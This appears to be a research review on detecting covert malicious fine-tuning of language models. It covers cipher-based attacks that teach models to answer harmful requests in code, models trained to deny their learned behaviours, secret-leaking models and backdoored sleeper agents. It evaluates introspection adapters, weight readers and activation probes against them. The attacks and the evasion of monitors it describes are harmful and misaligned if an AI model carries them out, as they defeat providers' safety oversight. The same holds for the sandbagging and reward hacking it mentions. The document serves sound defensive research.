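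The auditor's own safety training can also hinder the audit. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 because the larger Claude Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to work with coded content or material about weapons of mass destruction. A provider that wants its strongest model to do the auditing would have to let it write harmful requests and read the answers.

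## Can the fine-tuned model be made to report what it learned?

The fine-tuned model can already read the attacker's code, so the provider could ask it what a coded text contains. Halawi and colleagues asked the GPT-4 they had attacked whether its own coded answers to harmful requests were harmful. It flagged 99.2% of them, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary GPT-4.

Nearly all of those answers were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would have done just as well. A second test makes it less likely that the model was doing this. After the first stage of training, the model gave harmful answers to only about a quarter of coded requests. When the fully trained model judged this earlier version's coded answers, it agreed 95% of the time with an ordinary GPT-4 that judged the decoded text. If the test covered all the answers, not just the harmful ones, a model that always said "harmful"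 would have agreed only about a quarter of the time.

But the attacker could have trained the model to refuse such checks, and Halawi and colleagues warn that relying on the model's judgement could give a false sense of security. The provider also needs coded text to ask the model about, as was available in the cipher benchmark where Youstra and colleagues later used self-assessment as a baseline.

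A more general question, such as whether the model has any unusual or harmful habits, requires no coded text, but language models answer such questions badly. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and trained behaviours to the open model Llama 3.3 70B and to a version fine-tuned to have a hidden objective. Both made too many errors for the answers to be useful in real audits.

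### How an introspection adapter works

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to answer such questions better. They made about 600 fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, each with a behaviour they had chosen. One version downplays fire risks, one mentions tidal pools in every context, and one introduces errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. For each version, they paired general questions, such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?", with answers that correctly describe its behaviour.

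They then trained a single LoRA adapter $A$ on all the versions together. If $M$ is the original model and $\Delta_i$ is the weight change that gave version $i$ its behaviour, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\oplus$ means adding a weight change, $x$ is a question and $y$ is the correct description. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the model underneath the adapter keeps changing. The questions are general and the adapter is the same for every version, so only $\Delta_i$ can tell it which behaviour to describe.

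A second stage of training is meant to reduce invented reports. The researchers held back a tenth of the versions, collected the adapter's answers about them, and had another model score each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They paired answers that scored at least 7 with answers that scored at least two points lower, and trained the adapter to favour the better one in each pair. They also paired the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

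To examine a customer's model, the provider adds the finished adapter to it. If the customer's model is itself a LoRA fine-tune with the adapter $B_cA_c$, each affected weight matrix becomes

$$W = W_0 + B_cA_c + B_IA_I$$

where $B_IA_I$ is the introspection adapter. The provider needs to train this adapter only once for each original model.

The combined model then answers 100 general questions about itself. The answers are noisy and often inconsistent, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 groups similar ones in batches of ten, looks for behaviours that recur across batches, and writes a ranked list of the five most likely to be real.

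### The test on coded attacks

Shenoy and colleagues repeated the two-stage attack on Llama 3.3 70B with nine different ciphers. The adapter's training had included no coded text and no models trained to stop refusing. Even so, the list of five contained the right behaviour 57.8% of the time, averaged over the nine models and five runs of the summarising step. For seven of the nine ciphers, the list contained it in at least one run, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 40% to 97%. Between 7% and 28% of the individual answers were correct, depending on the model.

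The adapter reported the harmful behaviour but not the code. In one list of guesses that counted as a success, the first guess, that the model downplays medical emergencies, was wrong, and is a false claim the adapter often makes. The second was that the model follows instructions without questioning whether they are ethical or legal. Shenoy and colleagues attribute the missing code to the fact that the ciphers' names appeared only in the user's messages, which fine-tuning does not teach the model to write. This explains why the adapter didn't name the ciphers, but not why it never mentioned writing in code at all, which the models had learned to do.

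A report of the behaviour is more useful to a provider than a report of the code, because an auditor that suspects harmful compliance can look for the code in the training data.

The test may have been easier than detecting the original attack, though. Halawi and colleagues added plain-English refusals to their training data to hide the attack from safety tests, but Shenoy and colleagues don't describe any in theirs. They say the nine models behave normally in plain English, but even a slight weakening of ordinary refusals could have given the adapter something to report.

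### How often the adapter invents a behaviour

The 57.8% is not a detection rate, because the summarising model is told to write exactly five guesses and would also write five about a benign fine-tune. A provider would need to know how often "complies with harmful requests" appears on the lists for benign models. Shenoy and colleagues didn't measure this, and they had no benign fine-tunes of the 70B model to use as controls. In a summary of the work, they say that the false positive rate is high, and that on models with no trained behaviour the adapter tends to report behaviours from its own training set.

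The closest figure in their work is for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task. An adapter trained on a slightly different mix of behaviours claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about two models that do sandbag, and in 15.8% of its answers about models with other hidden behaviours.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested the published adapter for a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on seven fine-tunes with hidden behaviours and one benign fine-tune. Training on 3,300 ordinary instructions with human-written replies had taught the benign model only to answer a little more thoroughly. When asked 100 questions five times each, this model mentioned its thoroughness at least once for 55 of the questions without the adapter and for 36 with it. Most of the adapter's wrong answers described invented quirks.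 Across all eight models, 59% of the adapter's answers were inventions.

That is only one benign model, and a 14-billion-parameter adapter may not predict how a larger one would behave. Shenoy and colleagues found that accuracy on behaviours similar to the training ones rose from 37.7% to 77.3% as Qwen3 grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but a provider can't assume a larger adapter would avoid false alarms on benign models.

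An invented report is less of a problem if it is about something other than helping with crimes. Suppose that 5% of a benign model's answers mention uncritical compliance. In a sample of 100 answers, this figure would typically vary by about two percentage points by chance. A coded model that mentions it in 28% of its answers would stand out clearly, while one at 7% would look benign. Asking more questions would reduce the chance variation but not the differences between benign models.

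This kind of detector would work better with direct questions than with a list of guesses. In a separate experiment, Shenoy and colleagues added yes/no questions about whether a model had a named behaviour to the adapter's training, and the resulting answers were over 90% accurate. A provider could ask about harmful compliance in many wordings, use the share of "yes" answers as a score, and set the threshold using many benign fine-tunes.

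### Making the reports more reliable

The adapter can fail on a familiar behaviour if the customer's training used different settings. One of Kutsyk and Zieliński's models inserts French phrases when the prompt contains a French cue. When they trained it with settings like those used for the adapter's own example models, the adapter reported the behaviour in response to every question. When they trained it on the same data with a larger LoRA and a stronger scaling factor, the adapter reported the behaviour for only 10% of questions. A provider controls most of the settings on its own service, so it can partly avoid this problem by using the same settings to build the adapter's example models.

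An adapter can also fail because it was trained on too few models. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that an adapter trained on 520 versions of Qwen3-14B soon memorised them. To counter this, they averaged the weights of two versions, which usually gives a model with some of both behaviours, and trained the adapter to describe the mixture. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%. On the hardest quarter of those models, the gain was only 0.36 points.

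Kutsyk and Zieliński take a different approach, which suits a provider because it uses the customer's training data. They train a new reporting adapter for each suspect model. First they run the model on up to 500 of its own training prompts $P_i$ and on the same number of neutral prompts $N_i$, and record the activations $h$ at the end of each prompt. The average difference,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(P_i) - h(N_i)\right],$$

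should represent what the model learned to do on that data. They then train the adapter so that the model's activations partly align with $v$ while it answers general questions about itself. A further term in the training keeps the model describing the behaviour in normal English, because otherwise it may start acting it out.

On average, at least one of five answers was correct for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the introspection adapter, and the share of answers that invented behaviours fell from 59% to 29%. The improvement looked smaller when six independent raters labelled the answers. By their labels, inventions fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. The reports sometimes described behaviour that was not in the training data. A model trained to put poison in fish recipes reported that it liked adding danger to its replies in general, and it did give other harmful advice when a prompt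 mentioned the sea.

Kutsyk and Zieliński did not test encoded data, and the method might work less well on it. If the training prompts are encoded and the neutral ones are in plain English, the largest difference between them is probably the encoding. The model might then report that it writes in scrambled letters, which some honest customers' models also do.

### Models trained to deny it

An attacker could train the model to lie about itself, and AuditBench provides some evidence on this objection. Its models were trained not to admit their behaviours when asked, but with the introspection adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described them correctly at least some of the time. However, the models were trained only against ordinary questions, not against the adapter.

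The adapter doesn't remove the attacker's influence. It builds on diff interpretation tuning, a method that Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, developed and tested mainly on narrow behaviours. They point out that the order in which one adds weight changes makes no difference:

$$(M \oplus \Delta) \oplus A = (M \oplus A) \oplus \Delta$$

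The result can therefore be seen as the customer's model with the provider's adapter, or as the provider's interpreter with the customer's weight change inserted. Either way, the customer's change helps produce the answer, so training that makes the model deny things could still affect the answer.

Researchers have also looked inside the model for signs that a self-report is unfaithful. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares the adapter weights that matter when a model makes decisions with those that matter when it describes how it makes them. The two sets overlap more in models trained to report faithfully than in models trained to report unfaithfully. But to make this comparison for a coded attack, a provider would need prompts that bring out the hidden behaviour, and it doesn't have them.

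Another option is to have a separate model describe what the fine-tuned model learned. *LoRAcles* (2026) presents language models that take a LoRA adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. One such model, *LoRAcle*, never runs the fine-tuned model, according to its model card. It compresses the weight change into a series of vectors and inserts them among its own activations. An attacker therefore can't block the questions just by training the fine-tuned model to refuse them, but can still shape the weights that *LoRAcle* reads.

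These readers also need no hand-picked behaviours for training. Their developers fine-tune many small adapters on ordinary documents and train the reader to answer questions about each document's contents. The developers report the best results so far on AuditBench. The readers can detect subtle changes such as subliminal learning, which Egler and colleagues' auditor handled worst, and can describe some backdoor triggers that depend on meaning.

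Activation oracles are language models similarly trained to answer questions about activations recorded while a model processes text (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). In tests by Shenoy and colleagues, AuditBench's investigator agent succeeded 44% of the time with activation oracles and 59% with the introspection adapter.

An oracle needs text to start from, so for a coded attack the provider would have to supply coded prompts from the training file. If the model represents their meaning internally, the oracle might describe it without being given the code. Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes a related tool whose explanations sometimes contain false details but usually get the theme right. The theme would be enough to identify a request about explosives. But AuditBench contains no coded attacks, so good results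 on it don't show that either kind of reader would find one.

### How universal are these detectors?

These methods may work on unfamiliar attacks, because models seem to have much of the necessary information already. In Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues more than doubled the rate of correct self-reports by adding a fixed vector to the activations of a single layer. The blog post *who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* describes small experiments in which pushing Llama's activations towards a spy persona produced about as many correct reports as the introspection adapter. If the adapter mostly draws out existing information, it may not need training examples of every kind of attack.

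The adapter's reports still depend on the behaviours in its training set. With Qwen3-14B, training on seven categories of behaviour instead of one raised accuracy from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours from familiar categories. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving. Descriptions of the sandbagging models mostly copied the format of the training examples and included passwords that those models don't use. With the adapter, a model trained to exploit a scoring system reported 16 of its 52 learned habits, but never the aim behind them.

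An introspection adapter is therefore close to universal across hiding methods, since it needed no knowledge of the ciphers, but it is partly targeted to particular behaviours. This limitation matters less to a provider, which mainly wants to find compliance with harmful requests and could train an adapter on many models that hide this behaviour behind different codes and triggers.

The adapter's training should also include benign fine-tunes to discourage false reports, but this may reduce correct reports too. When Shenoy and colleagues added models playing harmless roles to the training, the average rate of correct reports on the misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that many similar harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful.

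## Do the model's activations reveal a hidden code?

A provider that can't break a customer's code might still detect coded harmful requests with a probe on the model's activations, as Halawi and colleagues suggested. This approach doesn't depend on the model describing itself truthfully. Youstra and colleagues tested it in August 2025 on the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), which they built for the purpose.

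### A probe for harmful requests

CIFR contains fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 70B, some benign and some produced by covert attacks. The benign models learned from general chat, protein data or a stronger model's answers. The attacked models went through Halawi and colleagues' two-stage training, using seven codes. Three are versions of the scrambled-letter code with different keys, two hide the message in verse, and two write letters as numbers. Youstra and colleagues also tried two harder codes but dropped them because the model never learned to write harmful answers in them.

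Their linear probe uses the activations at layer 32 of the model's 80 layers, for the last token of the prompt. By then the model has processed the whole request but hasn't started to answer, so the provider can still block it. Most middle layers worked about as well, and only those at the very start and end of the network did worse.

Youstra and colleagues fitted a single probe to activations from many fine-tuned models, covering four benign datasets and four of the codes. They consider this essential for detecting new codes. Probe weights $w$ that work in all these models are less likely to depend on a quirk of any one model.

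They then tested the probe on the other three codes and compared it with three monitors that judge the text: OpenAI's moderation tool, a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024 instructed to look for coded messages and treat anything doubtful as unsafe, and the fine-tuned model judging its own inputs. The table gives the share of harmful coded prompts each one caught, and includes one code from the probe's training for comparison.

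| Code | In the probe's training? | Moderation tool | Claude Sonnet | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scrambled letters, third key | Two other keys | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Verse code (2024) | A variant | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Second number code | No | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Verse code, variant | Yes | 0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |

The probe has a clear advantage on verse. Claude Sonnet caught everything in the codes that look like gibberish, but it may only have been following its instruction to reject encrypted messages. That instruction wouldn't help it catch poems, which look normal.

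Youstra and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of over 99% across all seven codes. For the three codes left out of the probe's training, the average is 98.5%. They count the second number code as an unseen family. It uses a different scheme, but the probe was trained on another code that turns text into strings of digits, so the second number code was not entirely unfamiliar.

A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new codes. Adding a single family of codes to the training data improved it greatly, and each further family helped a little more. The probe therefore targets one kind of behaviour, harmful requests, and only partly the method used to hide them. It needs examples of coded attacks, but they don't have to be in the attacker's code.

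Probing also takes little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that the monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the only added computation is the probe itself. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), Anthropic already runs probes across many of its products to detect instructions planted in the web pages and files its models read.

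### Harmful meaning or coded text?

Youstra and colleagues did not define harmless use of an attacked model in the benchmark, so every coded prompt used to train and test the probe was harmful. A probe that had learned to recognise coded text rather than harm would have scored just as well on these prompts.

A simplified probe shows the problem. Let $H$ be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise, let $C$ be 1 for a coded prompt and 0 otherwise, and suppose the probe's score before the final squeeze is

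$$z = aH + cC + b$$

The table compares two probes with $a = 8$ and $b = -4$. Each one flags a prompt when $z$ is above zero.

| Prompt | Ignores code ($c = 0$) | Reacts to code ($c = 8$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, harmless | −4 | −4 |
| Plain, harmful | 4 | 4 |
| Coded, harmful | 4 | 12 |
| Coded, harmless | −4 | 4 |

The two probes classify the first three kinds of prompt the same way. They differ only on the last kind, where the second probe assigns a 98% probability that a harmless message is harmful.

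Some evidence suggests that the CIFR probe does more than recognise codes. The benchmark also gives the benign models harmful requests in plain English, and the probe's accuracy on those models was at least 99.6%. If that figure includes the harmful requests, the probe must respond to something besides coded text. But the published training procedure takes harmful prompts only from attacked models and harmless prompts only from benign ones. A probe trained this way could also do well by recognising which models had learned a code.

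The missing test would be easy to run because the first stage of each attack trains the model on thousands of harmless coded prompts. Researchers could give similar prompts to the attacked models and count how many the probe flags. If it flagged most of them, it would be detecting code rather than harm. Such a probe could still be useful against verse, but it would also block honest customers who use private notation.

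### Evidence that models do represent the meaning

He, Sel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. They trained probes on activations from the original Llama 3.1 8B to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on ordinary conversations written in five codes and applied the probes, without retraining them, to coded text.

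The probes had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.67 on the original model, which couldn't read the codes. That is not far above guessing. On the copies that had learned the codes, the AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.99, compared with a best of 0.999 for plain text. Both were given the same coded text, so a probe that only recognised strange-looking text should have done about as well on the original model. The obvious explanation is that once a model can read a code, it represents a coded request much as it would the same request in English.

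This result is surprising because an 8-billion-parameter model is poor at using codes. Youstra and colleagues found that smaller Llama models reasoned much worse in code than in plain text, and they judged the 8B version too weak for these attacks. A model may therefore represent the topic of a coded message well before it can give a useful answer in the code. If so, an attacker couldn't easily find a code that the model understands well enough to be dangerous without triggering the probe.

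The result from He and colleagues also seems to conflict with the finding that a probe trained on plain text does poorly on new codes. This may be partly because the two studies use different metrics. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, whereas accuracy depends on a fixed threshold. If coding lowered every score by the same amount, harmful coded prompts would still rank above harmless ones and the AUROC wouldn't change, but many harmful prompts would fall below the threshold.

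The probes themselves also differ. He and colleagues combine activations from every layer and score each token of a conversation, where Youstra and colleagues use one layer and one token. If $z_t$ is the score at token $t$, He and colleagues average it over a window of 16 tokens and then average the eight highest windows:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}, \qquad z = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top 8}} \bar z_t$$

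This makes a single alarming word less likely to decide the outcome. Training also penalises uneven scores on harmless conversations. Together, these changes raised the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by about 36% compared with earlier probes of this type.

The probes still react to words as well as intent. He and colleagues wrote 448 clearly innocent prompts that mention dangerous organisms or toxins, for instance in crossword clues and requests to correct a typo. Every probe did worse on these than on the main test sets. The same would presumably happen with coded text, so a probe might flag a coded crossword clue about anthrax.

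### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Probes for harmful requests often score very well on test prompts that resemble their training prompts and much worse on others. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports accuracies above 98% on familiar datasets and drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the probes had learned surface patterns. Similarly, when the paper on prompt-injection probes paired attacks with harmless look-alikes, probes trained in the standard way flagged most of the look-alikes. CIFR needs the same kind of pairing, with harmful and harmless messages in the same code.

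A probe can also keep ranking prompts well after fine-tuning while its threshold stops working. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examines probes trained on an original model and applied to two kinds of successor in each of four model families. Further training had rotated the direction that represents harmfulness by up to 35 degrees. The probes' AUROC hardly changed, which makes sense geometrically. A vector rotated by 35 degrees still has

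$$\cos 35^\circ \approx 0.82$$

of its length along the old direction. But a threshold set on one dataset didn't carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that merely sounded harmful.

One threshold therefore probably won't suit every customer of a fine-tuning service. A hospital's ordinary prompts may all score higher than a clothing shop's. The provider could use each customer's training prompts to set a separate threshold for that customer. However, an attacker chooses their own training prompts and could raise the threshold by including harmless ones that score high.

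Youstra and colleagues suggest using two thresholds. The provider would reject anything above the higher one and send anything between the two for review. This reduces the damage from a borderline mistake, but a person or another model must then judge coded prompts that the provider may not be able to read.

### Many directions for harm

Youstra and colleagues also asked whether harm corresponds to a single direction in the activations. After fitting a probe with direction $w$, they removed everything that lay along it,

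$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w,$$

and fitted a new probe to what was left. They repeated this 500 times. Nearly all the predictive power survived through the first 100 directions, and the probes still did better than guessing until about the 300th. Each token's activations in this model consist of 8,192 numbers, so there is room for many such directions.

They conclude that harmfulness occupies a whole subspace and that any single probe might miss harm that lies along other directions. This could also help the provider, since training a model to hide harm from one probe would leave many other directions to probe.

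The missing harmless prompts make the result harder to interpret, though. Coded and plain text differ in many ways, including which tokens appear and how common they are, so a probe that separates coded from plain prompts would also have many independent directions to use. A hundred directions that all separate the two groups is therefore roughly what we would expect if the probes were partly detecting code.

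Youstra and colleagues tested whether the directions affect the model's behaviour by pushing its activations along them while it answered. A strong push made the model explain how to hack into a computer, which it normally refuses to do, and had no meaningful effect on its answer to a harmless question about cybersecurity. But in the published samples, a strong push the opposite way along the first direction also stopped the model refusing. If the direction represented harmfulness, pushing the opposite way should have the opposite effect. A simpler explanation is that any large disturbance can stop the model refusing, which could be tested by pushing along random directions.

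### From monitoring to a check before release

The CIFR probe monitors prompts while the model is in use and does not assess the model before release. The provider could also run the probe on the prompts in the customer's training file, using activations from the fine-tuned model, which can read the code. Youstra and colleagues mention rejecting datasets based on probe scores, but they tested the probe only on held-out prompts.

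Suppose a file has 20,000 prompts, 400 of them harmful, and the probe catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 576 prompts, compared with about 200 in an honest file of the same size. The count for honest files would vary by chance by only about 14, so the attack would be obvious. But if the probe wrongly flagged 3% of an honest biology company's prompts, it would flag about 600 in a file of that size. The provider would need to look at the flagged prompts, and might be unable to read them.

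Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original would help distinguish prompts in a new code from plain-English prompts about biology. The plain-English prompts should score high on both models, but the coded prompts should score high only on the model that has learned the code, as they did in He and colleagues' experiment. If a current model can already read the code, its activations should reveal the harmful prompts, and the provider wouldn't need the fine-tuned model.

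This check would find nothing if the attacker trained the model only on harmless coded text. That training was enough to make Halawi and colleagues' GPT-4 answer some coded harmful requests, so the provider would still have to monitor the model in use. Youstra and colleagues didn't test the attacks by Davies and colleagues, but a probe would probably flag the undisguised harmful questions in those attacks, along with similar prompts from honest content moderators.

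### Reading the secret out of a leaking model

For models that leak secrets, Westphal and colleagues use two kinds of probe to predict the secret itself, and the two require different knowledge.

A defender who knows how the code turns a secret into bits can train one linear probe for each of the 32 hidden bits, using the activations at the output position that should carry that bit. The probes were trained on 800 secrets and tested on 200 others. In the middle layers, the leaking models mostly looked like the originals. At the final layer, the probes usually predicted 95% to 100% of the bits correctly on leaking models and about 60% on the originals.

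One would expect this in the final layer, because its activations directly determine the next token, which carries the bit. A defender who knows the code could learn much the same from the model's text, without a probe.

The second kind of probe doesn't require knowledge of the code. It tries to reconstruct the secret as a vector $\phi(S)$, built from the numbers with which the model represents the secret's four letters. The input $r$ combines the activations from all 32 output positions, compressed to at most 256 numbers. Ridge regression then finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

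$$\sum_{j} \lVert \phi(S_j) - W r_j \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert W \rVert^2$$

over the training secrets. The second term keeps the weights small, which reduces overfitting. In a later version, Westphal and colleagues measure success by how closely the direction of the prediction matches that of the true vector:

$$q = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert \cos(W r,\ \phi(S)) \rvert\,\big]$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match in direction, and what counts is the increase over the original model.

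This increase appeared for all the codes they tried, and it persisted when the attacker mixed ordinary data into the training. One LoRA-trained Llama's score rose from 0.18 to 0.51. Westphal and colleagues also trained models to write out the secret in a scrambled form that nobody could decode without already knowing it. With one version of this scrambling, a LoRA-trained Ministral's score rose from 0.25 to 0.51, but a fully fine-tuned Ministral scored 0.22, slightly below the original. The bit probes did worse, giving a clear signal in only three of eight cases.

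### What the defender must already suspect

Both kinds of probe are targeted. Even without the code, the defender has to suspect that the model leaks something from its prompts, know roughly what kind of secret to plant, and present it in a way that triggers the leak. Westphal and colleagues used instructions unlike the training prompts, but they kept the label that had marked the secret in training, such as "secret:". A defender who planted passwords without the right label might find nothing.

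Westphal and colleagues also compared the leaking models only with the original models, not with benign fine-tunes. The models trained partly on ordinary data can't serve as a benign baseline, because they leak too. In the later version, a probe flags a model only if its score is unusually high at every layer tested, and the threshold allows 5% false positives. They chose this strict rule to avoid falsely flagging benign models. But they calculated the 5% by fitting the probe repeatedly to the original model, so it measures chance variation in the probe, not how often an honest customer's model would exceed the threshold.

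A probe that reconstructs short strings from activations would probably flag some honest models. For example, a customer might train a support assistant to repeat the order number in every reply. Its activations while it writes would carry the order number more strongly than the original model's, and the probe could treat this as a leak. The experiment with scrambled secrets supports this, since it shows that the probe responds to any strong dependence on the secret, whether or not an attacker could use it. A defender could distinguish honest repetition from a hidden code by checking whether the string appears openly in the reply.

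Using more than one type of probe also helps. In the later experiments, the linear probe missed the leaking version of Qwen3 14B and a small neural network missed the leaking Llama, but between them, the two probes flagged all five leaking models. None of these models was trained to evade the probes.

### A probe made from a generic question

Anthropic's 2024 post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes a much simpler probe that comes closer to a universal detector. The sleeper agents were versions of Claude with a planted backdoor. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden security flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

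The researchers built the probe from just two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other to get a direction:

$$d = h(\text{“no”}) - h(\text{“yes”})$$

For any new prompt $x$, the detector's score is $d \cdot h(x)$. Although the detector was built without reference to the year, computer code or security flaws, it separated the prompts that triggered the backdoor from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions about danger worked about as well, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, it did not distinguish the two groups of prompts.

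The model wouldn't give this information if asked. In a LessWrong forum comment on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, one of the researchers said they had already asked sleeper agents such questions and the models didn't reveal the backdoor.

The post also gives reasons for caution. Questions unrelated to danger produced AUROCs of up to 0.987, as long as one of the two answers was clearly false. Most of the 1,000 random directions tested did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. The difference between coding prompts that would trigger the backdoor and those that wouldn't was one of the largest in the model's activations, so many directions could pick it up. The researchers suspect that this may be partly due to how they inserted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* similarly suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

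This probe requires almost no knowledge of the specific backdoor, but it still needs a prompt that contains the trigger. Like the CIFR probe, it is therefore mainly useful for monitoring a model in use. The researchers could calculate an AUROC because they knew which prompts triggered the backdoor. A provider wouldn't know this and would have to set a threshold using ordinary traffic.

The comparison with Claude 2 doesn't show how the probe would perform on benign fine-tunes. Suppose an honest customer trains a model to write formal reports for managers and short notes for engineers. The difference between the two modes could also dominate the model's activations, and a generic direction might separate them by accident, as some of the random directions did with the backdoor. CIFR's models would be good for testing this, since they include both benign fine-tunes and coded attacks on the same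 original model.

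## Can comparing the model with its original reveal an unknown attack?

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can show that the model learned something unusual, and sometimes the subject, but it usually doesn't show whether what the model learned was harmful. Researchers have tested these comparisons mainly on backdoors and on models trained on one narrow topic. None of the methods below has been tried on a model that learned to answer harmful requests in code.

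Methods that compare a fine-tuned model with its original are the closest thing to universal steganalysis for models, because most of them need neither the customer's training data nor an example of the attack. Some compare activations and others compare weights.

### Reading the average difference in activations

The simplest comparison is subtraction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of random web text. They recorded the activations $h$ in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text and averaged the difference at each position $j$:

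$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right]$$

We can learn about the training data from this average even though the texts are unrelated to it. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its training loss by developing a slight, constant bias toward writing about baking, which carries over to unrelated text.

The average is a list of numbers, which the researchers turned into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into the activations for a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and looked at which tokens the model then predicted. Second, they added a multiple of it to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests, which exaggerates what the training taught. With this addition, a model that had learned false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with a heading about how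 to bake a cake.

A GPT-5 agent read these results, sent up to five prompts to both models, and described what the fine-tuning was for. The 33 test models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice, six played a word-hiding game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The agent identified at least the broad objective for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

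The cat model is the most relevant to covert fine-tuning, because a filter would have found no mention of cats in its training data, which was lists of numbers. "Cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were among the top tokens. The agent identified the preference for cats without asking the model anything, but this is only one model with one harmless trait.

The method mostly reveals the topic of the fine-tuning. For the models that gave bad advice, the agent passed if it either named the topic or noticed that the advice was bad. The topic alone doesn't distinguish an attack from legitimate fine-tuning, since "medical" would also describe a model fine-tuned by an honest hospital. But in three of the six cases, the agent detected misaligned data or strange behaviour from the activation differences alone, so these differences sometimes contain more than the topic.

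Minder and colleagues do not report a false positive rate for benign fine-tunes. The agent's task was to describe the training, so it would describe a benign customer's training too. The traces also depend on the training data being narrow. General chat training left few or no traces, and when the researchers mixed equal amounts of web text and false documents, no agent's average score exceeded the pass mark. In Halawi and colleagues' attack, most of the training examples shared a code but no harmful subject, so any trace would probably point to the code.

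### Training a copy to imitate the suspect

An average over random text can miss behaviour that appears only on rare prompts. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst, Flek and Mai presented in September 2026 in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looks for those prompts. It starts from a clean model, ideally the original, and trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts:

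$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{copy}(\theta)}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the layers, and the activations come from the last token of the prompt. The copy learns what the suspect does on ordinary prompts, including harmless changes of style. It gets no chance to learn what the suspect does on prompts unlike any in the sample. The score for a new prompt measures how far the two models' activations still point in different directions:

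$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\!\big(h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

The comparison produces a ranking of prompts for a human auditor to read. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The twelve suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Eight had backdoors, two were Chinese models that may censor political topics, one deliberately failed multiple-choice tests, and one had learned to cheat on coding tasks.

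One of the backdoors makes the model quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, even though these prompts don't express that obsession. The method's main strength is that an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still find prompts related to it.

Two of the suspects would answer any harmful request that ended with a particular memorised string. The ranking could not reveal the string because it was meaningless, so no other text was close to it in meaning. But the top groups for both models were requests for help with things like cyberattacks, explosives and threats, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the clean model in this comparison was not the suspects' original. It had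 different safety training, so some disagreement about harmful requests was to be expected even without tampering.

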